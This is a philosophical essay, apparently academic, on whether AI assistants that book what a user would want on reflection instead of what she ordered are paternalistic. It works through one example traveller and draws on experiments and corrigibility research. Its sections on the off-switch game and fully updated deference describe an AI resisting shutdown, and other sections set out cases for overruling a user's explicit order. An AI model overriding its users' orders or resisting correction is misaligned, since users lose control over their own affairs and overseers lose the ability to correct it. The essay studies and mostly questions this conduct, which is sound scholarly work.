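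*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) gives a less demanding account, describing "liberal paternalism" as influence that leaves people's options open but follows a substantive view of which choices are right for them. Software can follow such a view without caring about anyone, much as a chess program follows a ranking of positions. But the description fits a health app better than Dana's assistant, because the assistant works from an estimate of her own preferences.

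### Whether the company is the paternalist

The second approach is to look for the motive among the people who built or sold the software. A reviewer suggested to Kühler that if an insurer makes patients use a health app, the insurer is the paternalist. Kühler compares the app to a boy whose parents tell him to watch his younger sister. The parents may be paternalistic, but so is the boy when he stops her from doing something. The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because a boy has motives of his own. But it does show that even if the company is paternalistic, the software could be too.

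For legal and practical purposes, the company is the obvious place to look. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants should serve users' best interests as fiduciaries, with a duty of loyalty, and notes that the duty could bind the companies that design and deploy them. But knowing who is responsible for an assistant doesn't tell us whether it was paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks separately when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her flourishing, who has the standing to define flourishing, and to whom anyone is accountable if the system fails.

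Companies have the same problem as Cornell's legislature. One engineer may want to protect tired travellers, a manager may want fewer refund requests, and an executive may want more subscriptions. None of them has formed an opinion of Dana. At most, they believe that users in general choose badly when tired. Quong's definition concerns a particular decision that a particular person faces, and only the software has made a prediction about Dana's journey. An account based on motive may therefore have to combine the company's general aim with the software's specific forecast.

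### Whether the message is enough

Cornell's account avoids this difficulty, because an act can imply that Dana chooses badly even if nobody at the company thinks so. But it still depends partly on motives. Turner points out that the climbers feel insulted only because they believe the ranger is worried about their safety. If Dana is sure that her assistant has no opinion of her, she has less reason to think a train ticket expresses one. Turner thinks that, at least with paternalism, we should generally not worry much about an insult that we know reflects no objectionable attitude.

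People may forget this when a machine seems to have judged them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring users' motivations, warns that users may feel uncomfortable at being "perceived" by an AI, especially when its insights seem critical. The message therefore matters as something users may mind, but it is not a good test of paternalism, because a company could pass the test by keeping its assistant quiet. The functional approach is more useful here because it depends on what Dana's order can change, not on whether she finds out.

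### What Dana's bookings imply

In version A, Dana orders the flight and learns that she has a train ticket. Unless there is another obvious explanation, such as a sold-out flight, the switch implies that the assistant knows better than she does, so it is paternalistic on Cornell's account. How insulting it is depends on the assistant's record. She might shrug off one switch if the assistant has followed her orders all year, but an assistant that changes something every week is more like the husband who hides the BlackBerry.

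Version B, in which the assistant books before she has considered the journey, is more ambiguous. If seats were running out, the early booking doesn't have to imply anything about her judgment. Otherwise it may resemble Cornell's example of a father who gives his adult daughter a business suit, sincerely expecting her to like it, although she doesn't want to work in an office. Cornell thinks a present like this can be paternalistic by accident.

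Cornell's account differs from Shiffrin's and Groll's on Version C. Dana orders the train and gets it, and nothing she sees implies that the assistant checked her order against a prediction. On Cornell's account, there is no paternalism unless she could reasonably work out what happened. This is a small example of Turner's secret paternalism. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, warns about assistants that act for people without their awareness, and Cornell's theory applies least to those assistants.

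In version D, Dana has asked the assistant to do what she would want on reflection, so the booking does not imply that the assistant knows better than she does how to run her life. If she later orders the flight and the assistant books the train anyway, her earlier request weakens that implication but may not remove it.

### The same rule for millions of people

A company that runs the same assistant for millions of users is more like a government than a husband. Cornell thinks a general rule is often less insulting than one that singles people out. He uses this to explain why critics of the 1996 US welfare reform called its work requirements paternalistic, while few people object to tax breaks that encourage everyone to train for a job. The requirements implied that poor people in particular needed pushing. Similarly, if the assistant checks every user's orders, Dana can take the check as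 a judgment about people in general. She has more reason to feel insulted if it checks only users it has marked as impulsive.

But a uniform rule can still produce a personal message. The company treats everyone alike by predicting what each person would want, so when the assistant replaces Dana's flight, it acts on a prediction about Dana in particular. The company's users also lack the standing that Cornell gives to citizens, who help make the laws that restrict them and can restrict their fellow citizens in return. Dana has no vote on how the assistant treats orders. Cornell also warns that people feel alienated when a government seems to know best about almost everything, and an assistant that handles someone's travel, bills and shopping has many chances to give that impression.

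## Does acting on idealized preferences imply that the person is incompetent?

Whether acting on an idealized preference implies a low opinion of someone's competence depends on how the ideal person differs from the actual one. For example, Dana's assistant books what she would want if she were informed and rested. She may have excellent judgment and only lack a fact, but if she needs sleep before she can choose well, she is choosing badly for the moment.

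The table lists six ways Dana's idealized preference could differ from her order. In each case she orders the dawn flight and the assistant books the noon train, as in version A, and one added detail explains why the assistant expects the difference. The last column gives the result of Quong's test, which is whether the assistant acts on a low opinion of Dana's ability to choose well even when she has the relevant facts.

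| Step in the idealization | Added detail | Negative judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding facts | Dana does not know that the airport bus starts running only after the flight has left. | No, unless she ought to have known |
| Giving time to think | She orders the flight in five seconds between two meetings. | Usually not |
| Removing errors of reasoning | She has both timetables, but she compares the time in the air with the time on the train and forgets the trip to the airport. | Yes, a mild one |
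| Removing weakness of will or passing emotion | She thinks the train is better, but she is still angry with the railway about last week's delay. | Yes |
| Adding experience | She has never taken a long train journey, and travellers with similar tastes usually enjoy them. | Not at first |
| Revising her values | She wants to seem tireless to her colleagues, and the assistant predicts that on reflection she would care more about her health. | Usually |

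### Where the defence gives out

Adding facts is the easiest step to defend. Dana wants to reach her destination, and without the bus she will probably miss the flight, so supplying the missing fact only completes her own reasoning. The defence weakens if she is to blame for her ignorance, for instance because the airport sent her three messages about the bus and she opened none of them.

Imagining that a person had more time to think also doesn't seem to imply that she is incompetent. If she would choose well given an hour, having only five seconds doesn't mean she lacks that ability. But Dana may have had the hour and preferred to spend it on something else. Begon quotes Richard Arneson's observation that a person's settled values may include "a disposition to impetuous decision-making". If Dana likes to make travel plans quickly and live with the result, an assistant that imagines her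 reflecting for an hour changes one of her values, even though it appears only to give her more time.

In the timetable case, the assistant expects Dana to make a mistake even though she has all the facts, so Quong's definition applies. The judgment is mild, because almost anyone could make the same mistake and a single sentence would correct it. An explanation would help less with her anger at the railway, since she already believes that the train is better. In that case the assistant doubts her control over her emotions, much as the friend who hides the cigarettes doubts the smoker's willpower.

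Joel Feinberg's older account of voluntary choice gives some support to these four corrections. He held that a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person is coerced, lacks relevant facts, reasons mistakenly, is in a disturbed emotional state or has not considered the matter carefully. He thought that others may protect people from the harmful results of choices that are not voluntary enough. Apart from coercion, his conditions closely match the first four steps. However, they show at most that a correction may be acceptable. People who take a drunk friend's car keys are probably right to do so, but they still plainly doubt his judgment. Begon notes that few decisions are fully voluntary by Feinberg's standard, so an assistant that corrected every shortfall could rewrite much of what its users ask for, including choices whose only harm is some lost sleep.

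Experience and values have no counterpart on Feinberg's list. Nobody is incompetent for never having taken a long train journey, so inexperience resembles blameless ignorance, except that a message cannot remedy it. The assistant can still tell Dana that travellers like her usually enjoy the train and let her decide whether to try it. If she hears this and orders the flight anyway, the assistant implies by booking the train that she gives other people's experience too little weight. A long journey might also change her tastes instead of revealing them, in which case the assistant would be acting on preferences that Dana does not yet have and may not want to acquire.

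A disagreement about values does not have to involve a low opinion either. Two friends can differ about how much work matters without either thinking the other incompetent. But the assistant goes beyond disagreeing when it acts on the expectation that Dana will pursue the wrong things if left to herself. That expectation concerns the ability Quong most wants others to respect, which is the ability to form and revise one's own view of a good life. The charge is weaker if Dana has said that she is trying to care less about how she looks to colleagues, since the assistant is then helping with a revision she has begun. (Whether idealization changes people's goals or only their methods is a separate question.)

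The six cases also differ in how much it would help to tell Dana what the assistant knows. She could use the fact about the bus immediately, and a reminder about the trip to the airport would correct her sum. If she is angry, or cares about the wrong things in the assistant's view, a message may change nothing, but the assistant shows a low opinion of her by expecting that. So the explanations for booking the train that are most respectful of Dana apply in the cases where the assistant had least need to book it, because it could have told her what it knew. Inexperience is a partial exception, as is any case where there is no time to ask.

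### People who could have given advice

An economics experiment also contrasted telling people something with deciding for them. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, recruited 303 people in Cologne as "Choice Architects", who decided which options a later participant, the "Chooser", would have. Each option combined a payment that day with one six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less overall. In one set, the Chooser could have nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later.

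The Architects could write the Chooser a message, mark an option as inadvisable with one click, or remove it. They gained nothing from what the Chooser received. Removing an option also could not save the Chooser effort or temptation, because Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available. An Architect who only thought she understood the choice better could have given advice, so Ambuehl and colleagues treat removal as a sign that the Architect did not trust even an informed Chooser.

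Architects removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time and the most patient one 5.1 per cent of the time. About 38 per cent never removed anything. When Architects restricted the options, they said in 65 per cent of cases that the smaller set was better for the Chooser. One explained that he "wanted to protect him from himself".

The results do not fit well with the worry about weak wills that this remark suggests. If the Architects had wanted to protect people from the temptation of immediate money, they should have intervened less when the experimenters delayed every payment by a week. They intervened slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among Architects who restricted options, the most patient let Choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did. The Architects seem to have been enforcing their own ideal of patience, and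 they overestimated how far other people shared it.

They still took some account of how the Choosers felt about their own decisions. When a Chooser described himself as impatient, they imposed more patience on him if he often regretted his decisions than if he was happy with them.

The experiment is a limited test of distrust. Only 21.5 per cent of the Architects wrote a message of more than five characters, so many of them may have given little thought to persuasion. They also removed options, which Dana's assistant does not do, so the results are evidence only about motives. Still, a developer who decides what "informed and rested" means is in a similar position to the Architects. He may believe he is removing weakness of will from Dana's preferences when he is adding his own view of how much sleep matters.

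### Acting only to save her time

The assistant's defenders can say that it books without asking because Dana's attention is valuable. People often delegate small decisions, and an executive whose secretary books her trains does not conclude that he thinks she is incapable of booking them herself.

In version B, where Dana has not yet considered the journey, this is a good reply. Asking her first would give her no more to read, since the assistant sends her a message either way, but she would have to answer every time. If the assistant acts first and then reports what it did, she has to answer only when she disagrees. If she nearly always agrees, acting first saves her time and implies no doubt about her ability.

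The reply fails in version A. Dana has already spent the time needed to choose, and reversing the switch would take more. An assistant acting only to save her time would follow any order she gave.

An experiment on help at work did not find that offering help was less insulting than giving it unasked. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 571 American workers imagine that they were preparing a presentation with an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Some imagined requesting help, some received an offer that they could accept or decline, and the rest learned that the AI had "taken the liberty" of drafting slides from their data. They rated statements such as "makes me question my competence" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average threat was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the finished draft. Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening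 than requested help, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

In an earlier experiment by Harari and Amir with 761 workers, unrequested help raised the average threat from 2.37 to 2.70 when it came from ChatGPT and from 1.83 to 2.83 when it came from a colleague. So people may take an unrequested offer as a comment on their ability even when it leaves the decision to them.

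These results do not show that the assistant may as well book the train. All the averages fall on the "disagree" side of the scale, and the participants were reacting to short written scenarios in which nobody had given an order that the AI then replaced. The offer also began "let me help you with this". Harari and Amir did not test a message that only states a fact, such as when the bus starts, and such a message gives Dana less reason to think that anyone doubts her.

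### Outperforming everyone

A company might reply that its assistant plans journeys better than any human, so the company is not judging Dana in particular. Few people feel diminished because a calculator multiplies faster than they do. De Marneffe made a similar argument in defense of governments that correct mistakes everyone makes.

Quong's definition, however, does not require the paternalist to compare Dana with other people. An assistant that expects everyone to choose badly still has a low opinion of Dana. Fox thinks the insult of paternalism is just one form of a lack of recognition respect, which is roughly the respect people are owed as agents however well they perform. An assistant can fail to show this respect to all its users.

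The reply also treats the assistant's greater skill at planning journeys as grounds for doubting that Dana can use a good plan. If the assistant has more information or calculates faster, it can give her the result, as a navigation system tells a driver which road is quickest and lets her take the coast road instead. A competent adult can take advice from a better-informed source. To justify booking the train against her order, the assistant has to expect that Dana would handle the advice badly. Its own skill doesn't support that expectation, and not everyone would handle the advice badly, so the assistant has singled her out after all.

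Superior skill may even make unrequested help harder to accept. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers, in which unrequested help threatened them only when the AI was more competent than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 135 participants, in which unrequested help increased the threat more when the task mattered to a person's identity. Booking trains is probably not part of how Dana sees herself, as programming is for developers, so she may mind the switched ticket less than a developer minds unrequested code. Her feelings do not settle whether the assistant judged her incompetent, since she might not notice a low opinion or might not care about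 it.

### Judging the choice and not the chooser

The assistant might instead predict only that this flight is a mistake. Perhaps it can correct a booking without judging the person incompetent, just as an editor can correct a sentence without doubting that the author can write.

This makes the judgment less sweeping, but for Quong a low opinion of how Dana will handle tomorrow's journey is enough.

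The evidence behind the prediction also matters. If the airline cancels the dawn flight one day in three, the assistant's concern is with the flight, and it can tell Dana so. If she has regretted most of her early starts, the concern is with her, but the assistant can tell her that too, for example by saying "You cancelled three of your last four dawn flights." She may have forgotten, or she may answer that this trip is different. If she still wants the flight after hearing her record, the only remaining reason to book the train is that she weighs evidence about herself badly, which is a judgment about her rather than the flight. On Enoch's view, the assistant may be right about her but still isn't entitled to act on that judgment.

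It is especially hard to separate a choice from the person making it when a system works by inferring people's motives. *Behavior Latticing* describes Dawn, a program that takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days, has language models describe what she does, and then looks for motives that would explain it. Nine people rated Dawn's conclusions and the more factual statements of an earlier system on a scale from −3 to 3. For revealing something important about who they were, Dawn's conclusions scored 1.17 and the earlier system's statements scored −0.37. Dawn scored slightly lower for accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant.

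In a separate trial with twelve people, Dawn concluded that the time one participant spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was bad for him. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was bad. Still, he took the remark about how he spent his time as a remark about himself, and wondered, "do I have a problem?"

The researchers treat the conclusion as an error and mention the risk of paternalism. They still want such systems to do more than reinforce what people already do, so they suggest letting users edit the program's proposals or supply the first idea themselves. The participant could reject half of Dawn's conclusion because he had read it. If the program had moved his dinners to make room for research, he would have had to infer its conclusion about him from his calendar.

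## Are instructions commands, or evidence of what a person wants?

An assistant can treat Dana's order for the dawn flight as a command that settles what it should do, as a customer's order settles what a waiter should bring. Or it can treat the order as evidence of what she would like, and weigh it with everything else it knows about her. Computer scientists have built detailed mathematical models of the second approach, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and uses her orders as data about them. This evidential model gives a precise account of how an assistant could act on what someone wants instead of what she says, although the computer scientists who developed it were looking for a reason why a machine would let people correct it.

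### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design without this incentive. Their robot tries to maximize a human's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for her, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

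Suppose the human makes no mistakes, so she allows the plan if it is good for her and switches the robot off if it is bad. Let U be the plan's unknown value to her, and let switching off be worth zero. Acting at once is worth E[U], the plan's expected value. Waiting for her decision is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she stops the plan whenever U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the off switch.

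Real people make mistakes, and this can give the robot a reason not to wait. Suppose Dana already has a ticket for the flight, and her assistant is considering switching her to the train. The switch is worth €20 to her if the train is better for her and costs her €20 if it is worse. Asking her is free. The table gives the average gain from booking the train at once and from asking first.

| Assistant's confidence that the train is better | Book without asking | Ask a Dana who is always right | Ask a Dana who is right 80% of the time |
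|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | €8 | €14 | €10 |
| 95% | €18 | €19 | €15 |

When the assistant is 70 per cent confident, it does better by asking Dana, even though she is sometimes wrong. At 95 per cent, it does better by not asking, because she is more likely to block a good switch than to catch a bad one. Here, it stops asking once its confidence passes 80 per cent, which is how often Dana is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and find a similar pattern. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and less when the human's choices are a poor guide to what is good for her.

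They illustrate the second point with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. They think the car should not offer such a young passenger a big red off switch. Few people would disagree, but the equations don't distinguish toddlers from adults. They include only how reliably a person chooses and what the machine believes about her preferences, so the machine can also withhold the switch from an adult if it is confident enough.

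### Learning from orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a situation closer to Dana's, in which a human repeatedly gives a robot orders and the robot either follows each one or does something else. The human knows what she values and the robot does not, so it estimates her preferences from her orders, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as how much better it serves her, on average, than if it had obeyed.

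They prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she sometimes orders the wrong thing, a robot that acts on its estimate of her preferences can serve her better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. It becomes less obedient as it learns. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is the best choice, which it would have made anyway. Like this robot once it has finished learning, the assistant in version C books the train Dana orders only because its prediction agrees.

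These results assume that the robot's model of the human is right. In one set of simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model that left out some things the human cared about. It obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they gave it a model with irrelevant features added, it obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed the one that always obeyed. Suppose Dana likes dawn flights because her sister works at the airport and they have breakfast together. If the assistant's model covers only price, travel time and sleep, it will wrongly treat every dawn flight she orders as a mistake.

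Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps in a robot's model. A robot that uses one common estimation method should nearly always follow an order if it has seen no others, because it has no other evidence about the person. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period and check how often it would have followed each order if that order were the only one it had seen. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

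*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) brings the off-switch game closer to how engineers build such systems. The human sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate them, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. The original result still holds if she is fully rational. If she is not, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper therefore warns against learning methods that do not represent uncertainty.

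### How much Dana's order counts

Suppose that, of any two options, Dana orders the one that is better for her 80 per cent of the time. Before she orders the flight, the assistant has a prior, an estimate of the probability that the flight is better. She is four times as likely to order the flight if it is better (0.8) as if it is worse (0.2), so by Bayes's rule the assistant should multiply its prior odds that the flight is better by four.

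Suppose Dana is 80 per cent reliable. If the prior probability that the flight is better is 0.3, Dana's instruction to book it raises the odds from 3:7 to 12:7. The probability is then 0.63, so the assistant books the flight. If the prior is 0.05, the odds rise only from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 0.17, so the assistant books the train. The assistant obeys whenever the prior is above 0.2.

There is a good case for disobeying when the prior is 0.05. If that prior is accurate, the flight is better on five of 100 such journeys and the train on 95. An assistant that always obeys Dana gives her the better option 80 times, and one that always books the train does so 95 times. Dana orders the flight 23 times, and the second assistant overrules her each time, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in four.

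The model works less well if Dana insists. If each repetition were independent evidence, a second order would raise the probability to 0.46 and a third to 0.77, and the assistant would book the flight. But if she repeats the order for the same reason she gave it the first time, the repetition adds no evidence. She could keep asking for the flight and not get it unless she persuaded her own assistant with new information, such as that she is meeting her sister.

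### When there is nothing left to learn

Dana's order counts for less as the assistant becomes more confident in its own judgment. If the assistant starts with a 0.01 probability that the flight is better, her order raises it only to 0.04. The assistant deferred to her because it lacked information, so it stops deferring as it learns more.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, from Yudkowsky's research institute, discusses this difficulty for AI systems far more capable than Dana's assistant. An AI that is unsure of its goal may seem to have a reason to let people shut it down, since they know something about the goal that it does not. But it has a better option, which is to learn what they know by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer and can pursue its best estimate directly. If it foresees this, it may resist being shut down now so that it can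 finish learning and act later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply to the research group of Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?*

The obvious repairs do not work well. If designers made the AI believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about its goal, it would have no reason to let them decide. If they gave it doubts that no observation could settle, it would average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal. In the off-switch game, designers can make the robot more willing to wait by leaving it less certain than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot then serves the human less well, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

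Yudkowsky's institute is mainly worried about an AI that finishes learning and is still wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly might still lack some fact about the world that she knows, so her objection could be informative. That is a good reason for real assistants to be cautious. But in Dana's case we have stipulated that the prediction is correct, so she cannot complain that the assistant missed something. If it should still have booked the flight, her order must be more than a source of information.

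### Weighing an order or being bound by it

On Groll's account, a competent person's order does more than provide evidence, because it is structurally decisive and excludes other considerations about her good. On the evidential model, Dana's order can be at most substantially decisive, because every number in the calculation concerns how good the flight is for her, and her order is one more reason to think it is good. Her order counts in the same way that the wishes of Carl, Groll's incompetent patient, count for his surrogate.

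A defender of the model could add that Dana also wants people to follow her orders. Suppose again that the better option is worth €20 more to her than the worse one. When the probability that the flight is better is 0.17, booking the train gains her about €13 on average. If being overruled is as bad for her as losing €15, the assistant should book the flight. But if the better option were worth €40 more, the average gain would be €26, and the assistant should overrule her. Groll observes that once we treat self-determination as a value, it makes most sense to count it as part of a person's well-being. It then competes with the other parts, such as sleep. The designers could give so much weight to not overruling her that nothing outweighed it, but the assistant would then follow her order however strong the evidence against the flight.

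In *Respect for what?*, Grill defends a position between these two. A person may choose one thing but prefer another, and she might prefer a third if she lost some false beliefs. Grill argues that respecting her will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. On this view, Dana's order counts in its own right, not only as evidence of what she wants, but her informed preference for the train may outweigh it.

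Another way to combine the two views is to use evidence to choose a general rule rather than to decide each booking. Groll leaves open whether people have authority to give orders ultimately because of the good it does, as Mill and others have thought. A company might find that its assistants misjudge people so often that users do better if the assistants just obey. An assistant that followed this rule would not assess whether each order was wise, so in practice it would treat orders as commands. This resembles Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of obedience, but they mean it for the period before the models are good enough, and the argument for it weakens as predictions improve. But Bob, Groll's competent patient, would be entitled to refuse his feeding tube even if his doctor became very good at predicting what was best for him.

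In version D, the two views are compatible because Dana has commanded the assistant to work out her preferences. They conflict again only if she later orders the flight.

### Why literal obedience is not enough

An assistant that followed every instruction literally would be a poor one. Instructions are often vague. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she had not thought to rule out. Instructions can also contain mistakes, as when Dana asks for a flight on Tuesday the 14th and the 14th is a Wednesday. And circumstances can change after an instruction is given. If Dana asks for the dawn flight to reach a morning meeting and the airline then moves the flight to the afternoon, she would no longer want the assistant to buy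 the ticket.

Ellis and Huang tested how well people can put their preferences into words. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs themselves. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each participant's new choices from the old ones, and another predicted them from the instructions.

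The copy given a person's past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the copy given their instructions and 65 per cent for one given no information about them. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they were not easy choices. The instructions fell short mostly because people left out useful information. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's past choices, the predictions were right 73 per cent of the time. Participants were also poor judges of which copy would serve them better. When there was a difference, 56 per cent picked the better one, which was not significantly more than chance.

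These results support reading a person's words alongside her behaviour, but they are a weak reason to overrule her. The participants described their preferences in general terms and did not give instructions about particular lotteries. Ellis and Huang also counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person went on to choose. By that standard, an assistant that let her make each choice would always be right, while the copy that saw her past choices was wrong about a quarter of the time. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that this standard becomes doubtful when a person's statements and behaviour diverge, for example because she gives too much weight to immediate rewards. It may then be unclear what she truly prefers.

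### Interpreting an order and overruling it

An assistant that checks whether Dana meant Tuesday or Wednesday is using evidence to work out what she ordered. In version A, the assistant knows what she ordered and uses evidence to decide whether she should have it. Only the second assistant overrules her, though the arithmetic can be identical. Suppose Dana speaks her order aloud, the assistant mishears one order in five, and she asks for the flight on only one such journey in twenty. If the assistant hears "flight", the probability that she said "flight" is 0.17. In the earlier example, the assistant heard her correctly, and 0.17 was the probability that she was right. If the assistant here concludes that she probably said "train", it isn't being paternalistic, though it should check with her.

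An assistant can use what is good for Dana to help interpret her order. Few people enjoy a thirty-hour layover, so she probably didn't mean to ask for one. But if she explains that she wants to spend the time with a friend, that inference no longer holds, and an assistant that is only interpreting her will book the ticket. An assistant that is prepared to overrule her may still refuse, because it understands what she wants but thinks she is making a mistake. One way to tell the two apart is to see what the assistant does after she has made herself clear.

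An assistant can describe overruling a person as interpreting her order by appealing to her deeper goals, but the more general the goal, the more of her order it can discard. Yudkowsky's Fred asks for box A only because he thinks it contains the diamond, so someone who hands him box B can plausibly claim to have given him what he was asking for. An assistant might likewise claim that Dana really ordered a good journey and that the flight was only her idea of one. If it decides that she was really asking for whatever is best for her, nothing she orders can conflict with its own view of what is good for her.

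To limit this, the assistant should appeal only to goals that Dana had in mind when she gave the order. If she wanted to reach a morning meeting, a flight that now arrives in the afternoon defeats the purpose of her order. If she gave no thought to sleep, the assistant's prediction that she would care about it on reflection doesn't help explain what she meant. The assistant can still mention sleep as a reason to change her mind.

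Cases where circumstances change after an order is given are harder to classify, because Dana may never have considered what she would want if the airline changed the timetable. The assistant should normally ask her. If it can't reach her and the last train seats are selling out, it has to act on its best estimate of what she wants, and the evidential model is well suited to that. The assistant isn't overruling her, because she gave no order for the new situation.

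### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should treat instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework that covers how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. The Spec's basic structure resembles a system of commands. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own fixed rules at the top, followed by instructions from developers and then users. A user's instruction has authority because of her place in this order, whether or not she is likely to be right.

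The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Guidelines are at the bottom of the ranking, and context or a user's history can override them without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to say that swearing is allowed. The April 2025 version of the *Model Spec* explains that OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at this level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Here the model uses evidence about the user to set aside OpenAI's defaults, whereas Dana's assistant uses evidence about Dana to set aside her own order.

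OpenAI also wants its models to look beyond users' literal words. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, models should try to understand users' goals and clarify uncertain details, but help users "make their own best decisions". In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for models that take actions in the world. The *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant who works within limits agreed with a client. The assistant may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on which actions, subgoals and costs are allowed. It should prefer reversible actions and disclose any it cannot undo. OpenAI's announcement of its August 2026 update mentions no change to these principles.

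Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, draws something close to the distinction between interpreting an instruction and overruling it. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the goals behind them. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug, she presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. If she wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then do it her way. Claude may also decline a request or suggest another route to the user's goal, but it should not do something different from what she asked unless she wants it to.

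The constitution treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview. It also asks Claude to care about their long-term well-being, and here it uses a form of idealized preference, since whether a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether she would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic doesn't treat this as general permission to replace what she asks for with what she would want on reflection.

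Anthropic explicitly departs from the evidential model on human oversight of AI. It wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining oversight, and it does not want this priority to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgment. If Anthropic succeeds, Claude would still accept correction when it was confident it was right, which the problem of fully updated deference makes hard to achieve. This priority concerns people's ability to oversee and correct AI, not a user's choice of train, but it shows that a developer can ask for deference that does not depend on uncertainty.

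Models may not behave as these documents describe. Ellis and Huang gave models a person's instructions and her past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude went with the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this. The instructions were general descriptions that the models had to apply to new cases, so neither figure measures disobedience.

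Both companies' documents count against version A, in which Dana orders the flight and the assistant books the train. The free refund satisfies OpenAI's preference for reversible actions, but Dana agreed to a flight. Version B, in which she has not yet considered the journey, is less clear because OpenAI allows implicit agreement. The assistant could infer from her past bookings that she would agree to the train, but that doesn't show she has agreed to let it book one without asking.

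## Do idealized preferences correct a person's means or her ends?

An assistant that books the train against Dana's order is arguably still serving her goals, because she decides what she wants from the journey and it corrects only how she gets it. If so, the assistant is practising means paternalism, which corrects how a person pursues her own goals, rather than ends paternalism, which corrects or replaces the goals themselves.

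Dworkin makes much the same distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between what he calls weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist would make people wear seatbelts if they really prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he really prefers the wind in his hair, because the paternalist thinks the preference itself is mistaken. Dworkin also imagines a man about to jump out of a window. A weak paternalist may hold him back if he believes he will float gently to the ground, but not if he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, since that mistake concerns values and not facts.

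Julian Le Grand and Bill New argue in their 2015 book *Government Paternalism* that a state may sometimes correct people's means but should leave their ends alone. Means paternalism looks more acceptable because it requires no theory of the good life and corrects what is a mistake by the person's own standards. The man who expected to float will probably be grateful for the correction, but correcting the motorcyclist implies that he cares about the wrong things.

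The distinction between correcting means and correcting ends has little to do with force. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends outright bans, but only where people choose means that defeat their own ultimate ends. An assistant that blocks nothing could still be paternalistic about a person's ends.

### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein has done the most to defend the idea that helpers can correct people's means without changing their ends. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he explains that he and Thaler want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their model is satellite navigation, which helps drivers get where they already want to go.

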